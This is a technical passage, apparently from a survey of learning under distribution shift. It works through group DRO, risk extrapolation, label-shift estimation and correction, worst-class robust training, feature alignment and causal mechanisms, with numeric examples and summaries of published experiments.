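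For group risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 and a minimum weight of −0.5, the objective is 2.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.525. This gives the worst group a weight of 2 and the others a weight of −0.5 each.

Risk extrapolation is based on the idea that if the differences between sources continue in the same direction in the target, the risk will too. Suppose images of digits come in two colours, and colour matches the label for 80% of images in one training group and 90% in the other. A model that uses only colour has risks of 0.2 and 0.1, while a model that uses only shape has a risk of 0.25 in both groups. Group DRO selects the colour model because its worst-group risk is lower. Risk extrapolation allows group weights as low as −a, which makes the colour model's objective 0.2 + 0.1a and leaves the shape model's at 0.25, so it selects the shape model when a is above 0.5.

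In this case, the extrapolation can describe a real target. Weights of 8 and −7 on the two groups give a distribution in which colour matches the label 10% of the time (8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9). The colour model's risk on that distribution is 0.9, which equals the same weighted sum of its training risks. Krueger and colleagues tested the method on a similar task, Colored MNIST, in which the link between colour and label reverses in the test domain. They report that doing well in the test domain required higher training risks than group DRO would produce.

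More often, the combination has negative probabilities, which makes it a signed measure rather than a distribution. Getting 0.7 of the mass into cell D takes a weight of 1.4 on the second hospital and −0.4 on the first, which gives cell A a probability of −0.24. Each hospital has a cell that never occurs at the other, so any negative weight, however small, produces a negative probability. No target can have such a distribution, so the objective is then only a penalty on differences between group risks. Risks of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90 would give an objective of 1.725, which is impossible for an error rate.

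The penalty can also favour bad models. In the three-group example, a model with an error of 0.50 on every group has an objective of 0.50, so it beats the model with errors of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot distinguish a group the model has underfitted from one with inherently noisy labels, so it can force equally bad predictions on every group. Their simpler variant, which adds the variance of the group risks to the training loss, has the same weakness because it also favours equal risks even when they are high.

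### Extrapolation in a repeated game

Negative weights do not change the structure of the problem. The worst case is still one of m corner cases, which Rosenfeld and colleagues find unsatisfying because extrapolation should be harder than interpolation. They therefore study a game with many rounds. In each round, a learner chooses a model, an adversary chooses weights on the groups, and the learner incurs the resulting risk. After T rounds, the learner's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model chosen in hindsight:

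$$\text{regret}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta_t)-\min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}f_t(\theta)$$

Here f_t is the risk under the weights in round t. ERM in this game means choosing the model with the lowest total risk over all the distributions so far.

The game assumes that the parameters lie in a convex set and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with some minimum curvature. Least-squares regression can satisfy this, but neural networks and 0-1 loss do not. The game also assumes that the learner knows the groups' risk functions exactly, so there is no sampling error. Most importantly, it assumes that the learner finds out after each round which distribution it faced and can retrain.

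| | Weights zero or above | Weights may be slightly negative |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest regret any method can guarantee | of order log T | of order √T |
| Method that achieves it | ERM | ERM with random noise in its objective |
| Computation | convex problems | NP-hard |

The √T rate holds if the adversary fixes all its choices before the game begins. An adversary that reacts to the learner can make regret grow in proportion to T, whatever method the learner uses. Ignoring constants, the regret per round after 10,000 rounds is about 0.0009 at the log T rate and 0.01 at the √T rate. Extrapolation therefore needs more rounds to reach the same regret per round, but Rosenfeld and colleagues consider this statistical gap modest compared with the computational one.

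The computational difficulty arises because the difference between two convex (bowl-shaped) functions need not be convex. With a single parameter θ, suppose the group risks are θ² and θ⁴ + θ². Weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give θ² − 0.5θ⁴, which is zero at θ = 0, rises to 0.5 at θ = 1 and then falls without limit, even though neither group's risk is ever negative. With many parameters, such a function can have many local minima. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a fast method with low regret would also give good approximations for a notoriously hard graph problem, finding the largest set of points of which no two are connected. The noisy version of ERM avoids this difficulty only by assuming access to a solver for such non-convex problems.

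Surprisingly, for ordinary mixtures, a learner gains nothing in the best rate from knowing that the adversary can only mix a few known groups. The rate is the same as against an adversary that can choose any strongly convex loss. The lower bound depends on how strongly the adversary can pull the model in different directions, not directly on the number of groups.

ERM can be "minimax optimal" in this sense without contradicting group DRO's guarantee. Regret compares a learner with the best fixed model, which may be poor. If the two groups in the small example alternate, the best fixed output is 0.5, with an average loss of 0.25, and low regret does not guarantee a lower loss. ERM is also optimal only in its rate, so another method might have a smaller constant. Someone who will use a model on one target, without feedback, needs a bound for that target, and group DRO provides one if the target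 is a mixture of the groups.

Rosenfeld and colleagues reply that real shifts are seldom adversarial. If a model trained for the worst case is repeatedly applied to the same target, expecting that target again is more reasonable than preparing for the worst mixture. This is a good argument for retraining when labels arrive and mistakes are tolerable. They accept that the one-round guarantee suits safety-critical uses.

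### Comparisons with ordinary training

A large neural network can fit every training example perfectly. Its training loss is then near zero in every group, so changing the group weights has little effect, but its loss on new examples can still differ greatly between groups. The subtitle of the Sagawa paper, *On the Importance of Regularization for Worst-Case Generalization*, refers to this setting. Regularisation, such as a penalty on large parameters, stops the network from fitting every training example perfectly.

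Later papers disagree about how much the group weights contributed to the results of the experiments. According to Krueger and colleagues, group DRO significantly improved performance on rare groups in Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, even for a model with 100% training accuracy. Rosenfeld and colleagues say that on modern networks it did no better than ERM with strong regularisation. In either case, training losses are a poor guide, and it is better to compare worst-group error on held-out data.

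According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) found that no algorithm outperformed ERM when results were averaged over several choices of training and test domains. Many papers had tested their methods on only one, deliberately difficult choice, they note. A method could match ERM on average and still have a lower worst-group error, which is what group DRO aims for, but the finding undermines the claim that robust training generally helps on new domains.

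*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) cites four empirical studies in which DRO and related methods lost notable accuracy in real-world settings. A loss of accuracy under shift does not by itself show that ERM would have done better. Testing only one kind of shift is another limitation. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, a 2026 benchmark by Wang, Liu, Cui and Namkoong, addresses it for tabular data. Li and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of DRO methods on targets with diverse types of shift.

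Robust methods can beat ERM over long distances when the problem has a helpful structure. Xu and Zhu show this in a 2025 experiment with balls around one source. They fitted a regression with ten parameters whose equations depend on a random number ξ, and then widened the range of ξ at test time from between −0.5 and 0.5 to as much as eleven times that. All the robust methods kept a significantly lower test loss than ERM. The formula for the loss suggests why:

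$$\mathbb{E}\,\|(A_0+\xi A_1)\theta-b\|^2=\|A_0\theta-b\|^2+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)\,\|A_1\theta\|^2$$

Here A₀, A₁ and b are fixed, and ξ has mean zero. Widening the range elevenfold multiplies the variance by 121, so a model with a small second term keeps its advantage at every distance. The shift keeps enlarging the same term that robust training has already reduced, but few real shifts are this regular.

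Li and colleagues found more mixed results in a simulated stock problem with two products, one of which has a higher shortage cost. They gave DRO the exact distance to the target and drew 500 random directions for the shift in demand. DRO tended to improve on ERM as the distance grew, but not in every direction. It stocked more of the product with the higher shortage cost, which helped when demand for that product rose. When demand rose mainly for the other product and the assumed distance was much too large, DRO did worse than ERM. DRO can therefore do better or worse than ERM, depending on whether the test shifts resemble the worst case it was trained for.

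### Preference training for language models

Developers often train language models on human preferences, and users with different preferences form natural groups. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The margin M measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than a reference model does, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−M)). Standard DPO minimises the average of this loss, so it is a form of ERM. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) applied group DRO to DPO.

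Jian and Yang's method adds two kinds of shift within groups. Its uncertainty set allows all of the following at once:

- The group proportions may move within a total variation radius of the training proportions.
- Within each group, prompts may move within a Wasserstein ball, measured in the model's internal representation of the text.
- For each pair of responses, the preference may reverse with a probability of up to ρ.

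The pairs of responses stay fixed, so the set excludes targets where the model must choose between kinds of responses that never appeared in training.

Possible reversals lead to a simple formula. If a preference reverses with probability ε, the expected loss is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\log(1+e^{-M})+\varepsilon\log(1+e^{M})=\log(1+e^{-M})+\varepsilon M$$

The worst case is ε = ρ when the margin is positive and ε = 0 when it is negative. The ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whereas this loss is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ). For ρ = 0.05, that margin is 2.94, which corresponds to 95% confidence in the preferred response.

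Each training step moves the prompt representations in the direction that raises the loss, updates the group weights as in group DRO, pulls those weights back inside their ball, and then updates the model. Jian and Yang moved the prompts with a single gradient step in the main experiments, so the training loss is not a certified bound.

Their theorem shows that, for a simplified class of models, the trained parameters approach the best parameters for the robust objective at a rate of n to the power −1/4, where n is the size of the smallest group. At this rate, halving the error in the parameters takes 16 times as much data from that group. The theorem assumes that the data vary enough under every allowed shift, and it does not bound the accuracy on a particular target.

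For the main test, Jian and Yang built a dataset from short social media texts. Small language models completed the first few words of each text, and a scoring model rated the completions for anger and fear. In training, fear counted for 80% of the score and anger for 20%. A clustering algorithm divided the data into six groups. The tests changed one element at a time, and then all three together:

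| Element | Training | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | 40, 25, 15, 10, 7 and 3% | equal |
| Prompts | original | at most one word replaced by a synonym |
| Preferences | 20% anger, 80% fear | 80% anger, 20% fear |

The total variation distance between the two sets of group proportions is 0.317. The largest group radius Jian and Yang tried was 0.2, so the test with equal groups and the combined test both lay outside the uncertainty set at every radius they considered. Full group DRO would have covered the change in proportions, because it allows every mixture of the groups.

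The group shift was outside the set but not very harmful. Ordinary DPO's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell from 86.9% to 81.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and only from 88.8% to 88.2% for LLaMA-3.2-1B. Both are small models from 2024. The prompt shift was also designed to be mild.

The next table gives the three-level method's accuracy gain over DPO, in percentage points. The shifted figures are averages over the four shifted tests.

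| Model | Average accuracy, no shift | Average accuracy, shifted | Worst-group accuracy, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.08 | 2.57 | 4.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.09 | 3.95 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.82 | 1.11 | 0.45 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 5.31 | 5.24 | 4.72 |

For the Qwen models, most of the gain appears only under shift, as hoped. For the LLaMA models, average accuracy improves at least as much without shift as with it, which suggests that the method improved training in general instead of making the models more robust.

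Group weights seem to have contributed little on their own. In the test with equal groups, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a worst-group accuracy of 76.2% with DPO, 76.8% with group weights alone, 80.4% with prompt changes alone and 81.7% with all three parts. The 0.6-point gap between DPO and group weights alone is smaller than the variation between training runs. For LLaMA-3.2-1B, worst-group accuracy was 83.4% with DPO and 83.5% with all three parts.

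Jian and Yang also trained LLaMA-3.2-1B on a general set of instructions and tested it on six standard benchmarks, including mathematics and instruction following. The average score was 28.3 for DPO, 28.8 for the three-level method and 29.0 for Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy preference data. These benchmarks are closer to real use than the emotion data, but without a measured distance between the training prompts and the benchmark questions, the scores cannot support a guarantee for any choice of radius.

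## Handling changed class proportions

If the groups are the classes themselves and only their proportions change, the shift is a label shift, which is easier to handle than most. The inputs within each class keep their distribution, so a fixed model keeps its error rate on each class. Its target error is then

$$R_T(h)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}q_j\,e_j$$

where q_j is the share of class j in the target and e_j is the model's error rate on that class. Labelled source data provide the class error rates. The only unknowns are the k class shares, however many features the inputs have.

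If unlabelled target inputs are available, one can estimate the target class proportions and correct the model for them. One can also train the model without any target data, for the worst class proportions in some set. Both approaches assume that the change is a label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) cites an observation by Schölkopf and colleagues that label shift suits problems in which the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, while covariate shift suits problems in which the input causes the label.

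### Estimating the new proportions

In the clinic example, 90% of patients with influenza cough, as do 20% of those without it. Under label shift, these rates also hold in the target, where 41% of patients cough. The target's influenza rate q therefore satisfies 0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.41, which gives q = 30%.

Lipton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to any classifier and any number of classes. A prediction ŷ depends only on the input, so if the inputs within a class keep their distribution, the predictions for that class do too. Write p for source probabilities and q for target probabilities. Adding up over the classes gives

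$$q(\hat y=i)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}p(\hat y=i\mid y=j)\,q(y=j)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}p(\hat y=i,\,y=j)\,w_j,\qquad w_j=\frac{q(y=j)}{p(y=j)}$$

The probabilities p(ŷ = i, y = j) form the confusion matrix C, which records how often each prediction occurs together with each true class. In matrix form the equation is μ = Cw, where μ lists the shares of the predicted classes in the target. The procedure, black box shift estimation, has four steps:

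1. Train a classifier on part of the source data.
2. Estimate C on the rest of the source data.
3. Run the classifier on the unlabelled target inputs and count how often it predicts each class.
4. Solve the equation for the weights w.

The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, because the method requires only that label shift holds, that every target class occurs in the source, and that C is invertible. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since 1966.

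To correct the model, one can either retrain it with each example weighted by its class weight, or multiply its class probabilities by the weights and rescale them to sum to 1. The clinic's weights are 0.30/0.05 = 6 for influenza and 0.70/0.95 = 0.74 for its absence, which raise the probability that a coughing patient has influenza from 19% to 66%. The best rule therefore changes from never diagnosing influenza to diagnosing it in every patient who coughs.

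The equation also gives a simple test for label shift. Under the same three conditions, the class shares have changed if and only if the shares of predicted classes have changed. The test can therefore compare the classifier's outputs on source and target data instead of the high-dimensional inputs.

### How accurate the estimate is

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time on each of two classes, and it labels 10.8% of the target inputs positive. Solving 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.108 gives an estimated positive share of 1%. About 92% of the positive predictions are false, and the estimate depends on the 0.8-point excess over the 10% that the classifier would label positive if there were no positives. With 1,000 unlabelled inputs, the rate of positive predictions has a standard error of 0.98 percentage points. Dividing by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 gives a standard error of 1.2 points for the positive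 share, which is larger than the 1% estimate.

The next table repeats the calculation for other classifiers. The true share is 1% in every row.

| Accuracy on each class | Rate of positive predictions | Standard error of the share | Smallest singular value, balanced source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.2% | 7.8 points | 0.10 |
| 90% | 10.8% | 1.2 points | 0.40 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 0.4 points | 0.49 |
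| 100% | 1.0% | 0.3 points | 0.50 |

These figures treat the classifier's accuracy as known. If the 10% false-positive rate is estimated from 1,000 negative source examples, the standard error in the second row rises from 1.2 to 1.7 points.

The last column of the table is the quantity that controls the error in general. The smallest singular value of C, written σ_min, is the shortest length to which C can shrink a vector of length 1. When σ_min is small, very different class shares can produce almost the same predictions, so a little noise in the predictions causes a large error in the weights. Lipton and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

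$$\|\hat w-w\|^2\;\le\;\frac{A}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2\log n}{n}+\frac{k\log m}{m}\right)$$

where n is the number of labelled source examples, m is the number of unlabelled target inputs and A is a constant. The first term covers errors in the confusion matrix. It grows with the size of the weights, and so with the size of the shift. The second term covers errors in the predicted shares.

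A better classifier raises σ_min, but even a perfect one raises it only to the share of the rarest source class. If 5% of the source is positive, σ_min can be at most 0.05, and it is 0.044 for the classifier with 90% accuracy. The theorem also requires n > 80 log(n)/σ_min². With that classifier, this means about 4,200 source examples if the classes are balanced and about 540,000 if the split is 95:5. The theorem is conservative, but rare source classes do cause a problem that more target data cannot solve.

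### Regularised and maximum-likelihood estimates

Inverting an estimated confusion matrix can go badly wrong. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out that in a small sample the estimate of C can be arbitrarily close to a matrix with no inverse, which makes the weights arbitrarily bad. Their method instead estimates θ = w − 1, which is zero for every class when nothing has shifted:

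$$\hat\theta=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\|\hat C\theta-\hat b\|_2+\Delta\,\|\theta\|_2$$

Here b̂ is the change in predicted class shares from source to target, and Δ is an upper limit on the error in the estimated confusion matrix. The second term pulls the estimate towards no shift when that matrix is uncertain. The resulting error bound still has σ_min in the denominator, but it holds for any sample size and, by the paper's comparison, improves on the earlier bound by a factor of k.

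The method then applies only part of the correction, using weights of 1 + λθ̂ with λ between 0 and 1. In the clinic example, λ = 0.5 would give weights of 3.5 and 0.87, which correspond to an influenza rate of 17.5%, halfway between the source rate and the estimate. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues prove that the retrained classifier's excess loss on the target is at most

$$\text{sampling error}\;+\;(1-\lambda)\,\|\theta\|_2\;+\;\lambda\cdot(\text{error in }\hat\theta)$$

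Ignoring the estimate (λ = 0) adds error proportional to the shift, and using it in full (λ = 1) adds error proportional to the estimation error. With 10,000 source examples for estimating the weights, σ_min = 0.044 and shifts no larger than ‖θ‖ = 0.2, the suggested rule for choosing between these extremes makes the correction worthwhile only with about 21,000 or more target inputs, ignoring logarithmic factors. For shifts of up to 1, about 860 target inputs are enough. On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, partial weights reportedly raised accuracy by at least 10% over both full weights and no weights when target samples were small.

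Maximum likelihood uses the classifier's probabilities instead of just its predicted classes. It chooses the class shares under which the observed target inputs are most probable. A standard algorithm starts from the source shares, rescales the classifier's probabilities to match them, averages the rescaled probabilities over the target inputs to get new shares, and repeats. In the clinic example, the first round gives an influenza rate of 8.2%, which is the answer under covariate shift. The second gives 12.5%, and later rounds approach 30%.

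This method usually needs calibrated probabilities. For example, about 70% of the inputs to which the model gives a probability of 0.7 for a class must belong to that class. Otherwise the two approaches are closely related. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) reports that Garg, Wu and colleagues showed in 2020 that the objectives of the two approaches are equivalent in theory.

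No method can recover the shares if one class looks exactly like a mixture of others. Suppose fever is the only symptom on record. Disease A always causes it, disease B never does, and disease C causes it in half of patients. Any two of the diseases are easy to tell apart in a large sample, but a target in which half the patients have fever could be all C, or half A and half B. Lecestre measures how close a problem is to this situation by the smallest total variation distance between a mixture of some of the classes and a mixture of the rest. This distance plays the same role in the error bounds as σ_min. It is zero in the fever example and 0.7 in the clinic example.

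### Confidence regions and prediction sets

The bounds so far contain unknown constants, so a user cannot turn them into a confidence interval. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, a paper of September 2026, give regions that are valid at any sample size. They first compute a confidence interval for every entry of C and every predicted share, and then keep all non-negative weights that are consistent with those intervals:

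$$\overline{C}\,w\ge\underline{\mu},\qquad \underline{C}\,w\le\overline{\mu},\qquad w\ge 0$$

A bar above a symbol marks the upper end of its interval, and a bar below marks the lower end. The true weights satisfy these inequalities whenever every interval contains its true value. Since the inequalities are linear, standard software can find the largest and smallest possible weight for each class.

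The 1% example shows a simple version of this calculation. Suppose the intervals are 0.89 to 0.91 for accuracy on positives, 0.09 to 0.11 for the false-positive rate, and 0.089 to 0.127 for the rate of positive predictions. The largest share of positives consistent with these intervals is (0.127 − 0.09)/(0.89 − 0.09) = 4.6%, and the smallest is zero.

An earlier method by Si and colleagues (2023) solved the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers. Li, Han and Ma explain that this can use the upper end of a matrix entry's interval in one step and the lower end in another, so no single matrix produces the resulting bounds. In simulations, the older method's intervals were about 1.2 times as long as the new method's for two classes, and typically about 1,900 times as long for 200 or more. The new method took less than two seconds for 500 classes.

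The regions can also be used to build prediction sets, which list several labels instead of one and contain the true label with a chosen probability. The method scores each possible label by how poorly it fits the input, and the set contains every label whose score is within a threshold. To choose the threshold, the method weights a source calibration sample by class to match the target, then sets the threshold so that 90% of the true labels' scores, for example, fall below it. Since the weights are uncertain, Li, Han and Ma use the highest threshold that any weights in the region produce. If the region contains the true weights with probability 1 − δ, the set contains the true label with probability at least 0.9 − δ.

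The experiments used two image datasets and two news datasets. On N24News, which has 24 classes of news article, prediction sets based on a single estimate of the weights fell below 90% coverage under the most extreme shifts. Sets based on the regions stayed above 90% but were larger. The smallest of these used the full region, with the threshold set to the highest value found at 1,000 random points. That search can miss the true maximum, so the formal guarantee applies only to the larger sets, which use separate limits for each class.

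Combining the region with the formula for target error bounds the error of a single predicted label, which a prediction set does not do. If positives make up at most 4.6% of the target, a model with error rates of 0.02 on negatives and 0.40 on positives has a target error of at most 0.02 + 0.046 × 0.38 = 0.037.

### Guarding against unknown proportions

Even without a target sample, the formula for target error gives an upper bound. Under exact label shift, the target error is a weighted average of the class error rates, so, as with groups, it cannot exceed the largest of them, whatever the class proportions. Suppose the source is 95% negative and the model again has error rates of 0.02 on negatives and 0.40 on positives. Its source error is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.039. Reversing the proportions raises the error to 0.381, and a target with only positives has an error of 0.40.

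Unusually, this guarantee does not weaken as the class proportions move further from the source. It would be much looser without the label shift assumption. The reversal makes positives 19 times as common, and the worst case over all distributions with a density ratio of at most 19 is 19 × 0.039 = 0.74.

A worst-class error of 0.40 may be too high to be useful, and it may be unnecessary to prepare for a target that consists entirely of one class. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, therefore minimise the worst risk over class proportions near those of the training data:

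$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\pi:\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\,p)\le r}\;\sum_{y}\pi_y\,R_y(\theta)$$

Here p contains the class proportions in training, π contains the new ones and R_y is the risk on class y. With an unlimited radius, the objective is the risk on the worst class. The next table gives the guarantee for the model with error rates of 0.02 and 0.40.

| KL radius | Largest share of positives | Worst-case error |
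|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.039 |
| 0.14 | 20% | 0.096 |
| 0.83 | 50% | 0.210 |
| 2.65 | 95% | 0.381 |
| 3.00 or more | 100% | 0.400 |

Training works as in group DRO, with each class as a group, except that whenever the class weights leave the ball, the next update pulls them back towards the training proportions. Zhang and colleagues use this approximate step because finding the nearest point in the ball took more than a minute for 1,000 classes, which would add about 69 days over 100,000 training steps.

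### Experiments with adversarial class proportions

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image network, on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes in roughly equal proportions. Ordinary training gave an average error of about 24%, but about 80% on some classes. The three classes with the highest error had equal numbers of training images, and their errors had little to do with class frequency, so balancing the data would not have helped.

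Each model was evaluated on the class proportions that gave it the highest validation error within a chosen KL threshold. Robust training reduced this error by about 2.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training. On the training images, the reduction was about 8 points for large shifts, so most of the improvement did not carry over to new images. Even after a 2.5-point reduction, the error on the hardest classes would be far above the average.

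The best training radius was 0.1. Smaller radii helped less, and larger ones made training unstable. A radius of 0.1 is small for ImageNet, since it allows a target to drop only about 95 of the 1,000 classes if the rest remain equally common. The tests included thresholds up to and above 3, and at 3 a target can consist of just 50 equally common classes. Most of the measured improvement was therefore on shifts larger than the training radius allows. Zhang and colleagues also note that the radius does not correspond to the robustness the model achieves, even on the training data.

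Other methods did worse on ImageNet. A worst-class method from Mohri and colleagues (2019) either adjusted its class weights too slowly to differ from ordinary training or used steps so large that training failed. Training from the start on one fixed set of difficult proportions did not produce the same improvement on hard classes and made the easy ones significantly worse. On CIFAR-100, with a smaller network, robust training again consistently beat ordinary training, and the worst-class method matched robust training under large shifts.

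A later method leaves the network unchanged. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, use a labelled validation set to find class weights g, and then predict the class with the largest value of

$$\frac{g_i}{p_i}\times(\text{model's probability for class } i)$$

They prove that, for suitable losses, the best possible robust model has probabilities of this form. The user can centre the ball on, for example, equal proportions or an estimate of the target's proportions, and can reuse the same network for several radii.

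If 5% of the source is positive and g is equal for both classes, the rule predicts positive whenever the model's probability is above 0.05 instead of 0.5. Suppose this raises the error rate on negatives from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers the error rate on positives from 0.40 to 0.15. The worst-case error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, but the error on the source rises from 0.039 to 0.103. Someone who expects the proportions to stay about the same would do better with the original model.

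Wei and colleagues prove a bound for the worst-case loss that has two error terms. One shrinks as the validation set grows. The other is the average error in the model's probabilities, which more validation data do not reduce. The theorem also requires enough examples of the rarest class. For 1,000 equally common classes and 95% confidence, it requires about 85,000 validation examples.

### Rare, missing and confusable classes

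If a class is rare in the source, both approaches have too little data on it. In the training part of nuImages, a set of street scenes, trailers make up 0.15% of the large labelled objects from Singapore and 3.8% of those from Boston, so their weight is about 26 when Singapore is the source. The training and validation parts together contain only 187 large images of trailers from Singapore for both training a model and measuring its error. The worst-class guarantee requires an estimate of the error on every class, so one rare class can make the guarantee uninformative.

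If a class is missing from the source, its weight is infinite, and the confusion matrix and class error rates contain no information about it. A model that can only output source classes gets every example of the new class wrong. In the two-class example, if the new class makes up a share s of the target, the error can be as high as (1 − s) × 0.40 + s, which is 0.46 for s = 0.1.

A class missing from the training data also distorts the estimated shares of the others. In the earlier example, the classifier has 90% accuracy and 1% of the target inputs are positive. If 2% of the inputs now come from an unknown class and the classifier labels them all positive, the rate of positive predictions rises to 12.6% and the estimated share of positives rises to 3.2%. The predictions don't reveal the mistake, because any rate between 10% and 90% is consistent with label shift.

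Lecestre reports that, for maximum likelihood, the error added by this kind of contamination depends only on how much of the target is contaminated, not on what the contaminating inputs look like. A small amount of contamination therefore adds limited error, but that error can still be several times the proportion of a rare class.

The data sometimes contain evidence against label shift. If only 5% of predictions were positive, the equation would give a negative share, which under label shift could only result from sampling error. Similarly, the confidence region of Li, Han and Ma can be empty, in which case they set the weights of the affected classes to zero. But under label shift the region contains the true weights with probability at least 1 − δ, so an empty region is strong evidence against the assumption, and reporting this to the user would be safer than continuing.

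When the classifier confuses two classes, σ_min is close to zero. The data may still determine their combined share accurately, so a user who does not need to tell them apart can merge them. Robust training does not avoid the problem. If the two classes have the same input distribution, a model's error rates on them sum to at least 1, so the worst-class error is at least 0.5. The guarantee remains valid but is too weak to be of much use.

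### Inputs that change within a class

The class proportions and the inputs within each class often change together. For instance, trailers are more common in Boston and may also look different there. This is relaxed label shift when the changes within classes are limited.

A small change in the classifier's error rates can make the estimate badly wrong. If the false-positive rate of the classifier with 90% accuracy rises from 10% in the source to 12% in the target, a true share of 1% is estimated as 3.5%. Collecting more unlabelled inputs reduces the variance of the estimate but does not correct this bias.

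Li, Han and Ma demonstrated the effect on prediction sets in a simulation with five classes. They increased the variance of the target inputs within each class by 20% and measured how often sets with nominal coverage of 90% contained the true label. The sets used a separate limit for each class.

| Sample size | Regions, label shift holds | Regions, inputs also change | True weights, inputs also change |
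|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 93.9% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 500 | 94.0% | 91.7% | 87.3% |
| 5,000 | 92.8% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| 50,000 | 90.9% | 88.0% | 87.3% |
| 100,000 | 90.7% | 87.7% | 87.2% |

With small samples, the regions happen to be wide enough to make up for the violated assumption, but they narrow as the sample grows, and coverage falls below 90%. Similarly, in the nuImages experiment, sets based on the true class weights fell short of 90% coverage, while those based on the regions exceeded it. Li, Han and Ma warn that this is an empirical result, not a guarantee.

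The worst-class guarantee also fails, because the class error rates themselves can change. A weaker version holds if the input distribution of each class moves by at most a known amount t in total variation distance. The error on each class then rises by at most t, so the bound in the two-class example becomes 0.40 + t. This is 0.50 for t = 0.1 and vacuous for t of 0.6 or more. Unlabelled target inputs are generally not enough to determine t, because their classes are unknown.

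### Why aligning features can raise the error

A popular way to handle changed inputs is to train a network whose features have the same distribution on source and target. When class proportions differ, this can increase the error. If the feature distributions are identical, the model predicts each class at the same rate in both domains. The true proportions differ, so it must make mistakes in at least one domain.

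To put a number on this, write Y for the labels and Z for the features. The difference between the true and predicted class shares in a domain is at most the error there, and the predicted shares in the two domains can differ by no more than the features do. Adding these up gives

$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\;\ge\;\mathrm{TV}(Y_S,Y_T)-\mathrm{TV}(Z_S,Z_T)$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If the 95:5 split reverses, the distance between the class shares is 0.90. With perfectly aligned features and a source error of 0.039, the target error is at least 0.861. The original model, with no alignment, has a target error of 0.381.

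Zhao, des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound of this kind with a different distance:

$$R_S(h)+R_T(h)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\Big(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\Big)^2$$

This bound holds when the class shares are at least as far apart as the features. The distance d_JS is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. For the reversed split and perfectly aligned features, the right side is about 0.36 with base-2 logarithms, so the total variation bound is tighter in this example. Both bounds are reasons not to align features completely when the class shares have changed a lot.

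One remedy is to weight the source classes to match their estimated target shares before aligning. Under exact label shift, the weighted source inputs already have the target distribution, so no alignment is needed. Under relaxed label shift, alignment can then address the changes within classes. But the weights come from an equation that relaxed label shift violates, and errors in them can cause the network to align source examples of one class with target examples of another.

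*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 adaptation methods on more than 500 pairs of source and target distributions, covering images, text and tables. The methods failed more widely under changed class proportions than earlier work had suggested. A two-step correction balances the classes during training, using predicted labels for the target inputs, and then adjusts the finished classifier to the estimated target proportions. It often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed a lot, and changed accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same. These are average gains on targets whose labels were available for scoring, and they do not bound the error on a new target.

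## Assuming how the distribution changes

Under label shift, the worst-class guarantee holds for any class proportions because the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Other assumptions can extend a guarantee to inputs that the source never produces. One can assume that causes keep having the same effects, that a curve varies no more sharply outside the observed range than inside it, or that the data moved from source to target in small steps. Source data can contradict some of these assumptions but cannot confirm any for a distant target.

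### Stable causal mechanisms

Suppose a model has to predict the severity of a disease, Y, from a patient's exposure to a pollutant, X₁, and the level of a protein in the blood, X₂. Exposure causes the disease, and the disease raises the protein level:

$$Y=X_1+e,\qquad X_2=Y+u+s$$

X₁, e and u are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The last term, s, is the effect of a drug that raises the protein level without affecting the disease. No source patient takes the drug, so s = 0 in training, but every target patient takes it.

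Least squares on both inputs predicts ½X₁ + ½X₂, because the protein level carries information about e. Its error for a target patient is ½e − ½u − ½s, so its expected squared error is 0.5 + s²/4. A model that uses X₁ alone has error e, so its expected squared error is 1 for every s. The model that uses both inputs is better until s reaches about 1.4, but at s = 10 its expected squared error is 25.5.

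The same process produces Y in source and target, but the distribution of Y given both inputs differs because a high protein level no longer indicates severe disease. This is concept shift, and importance weighting would not correct it even if the density ratio were known exactly, because the method reuses the source labels.

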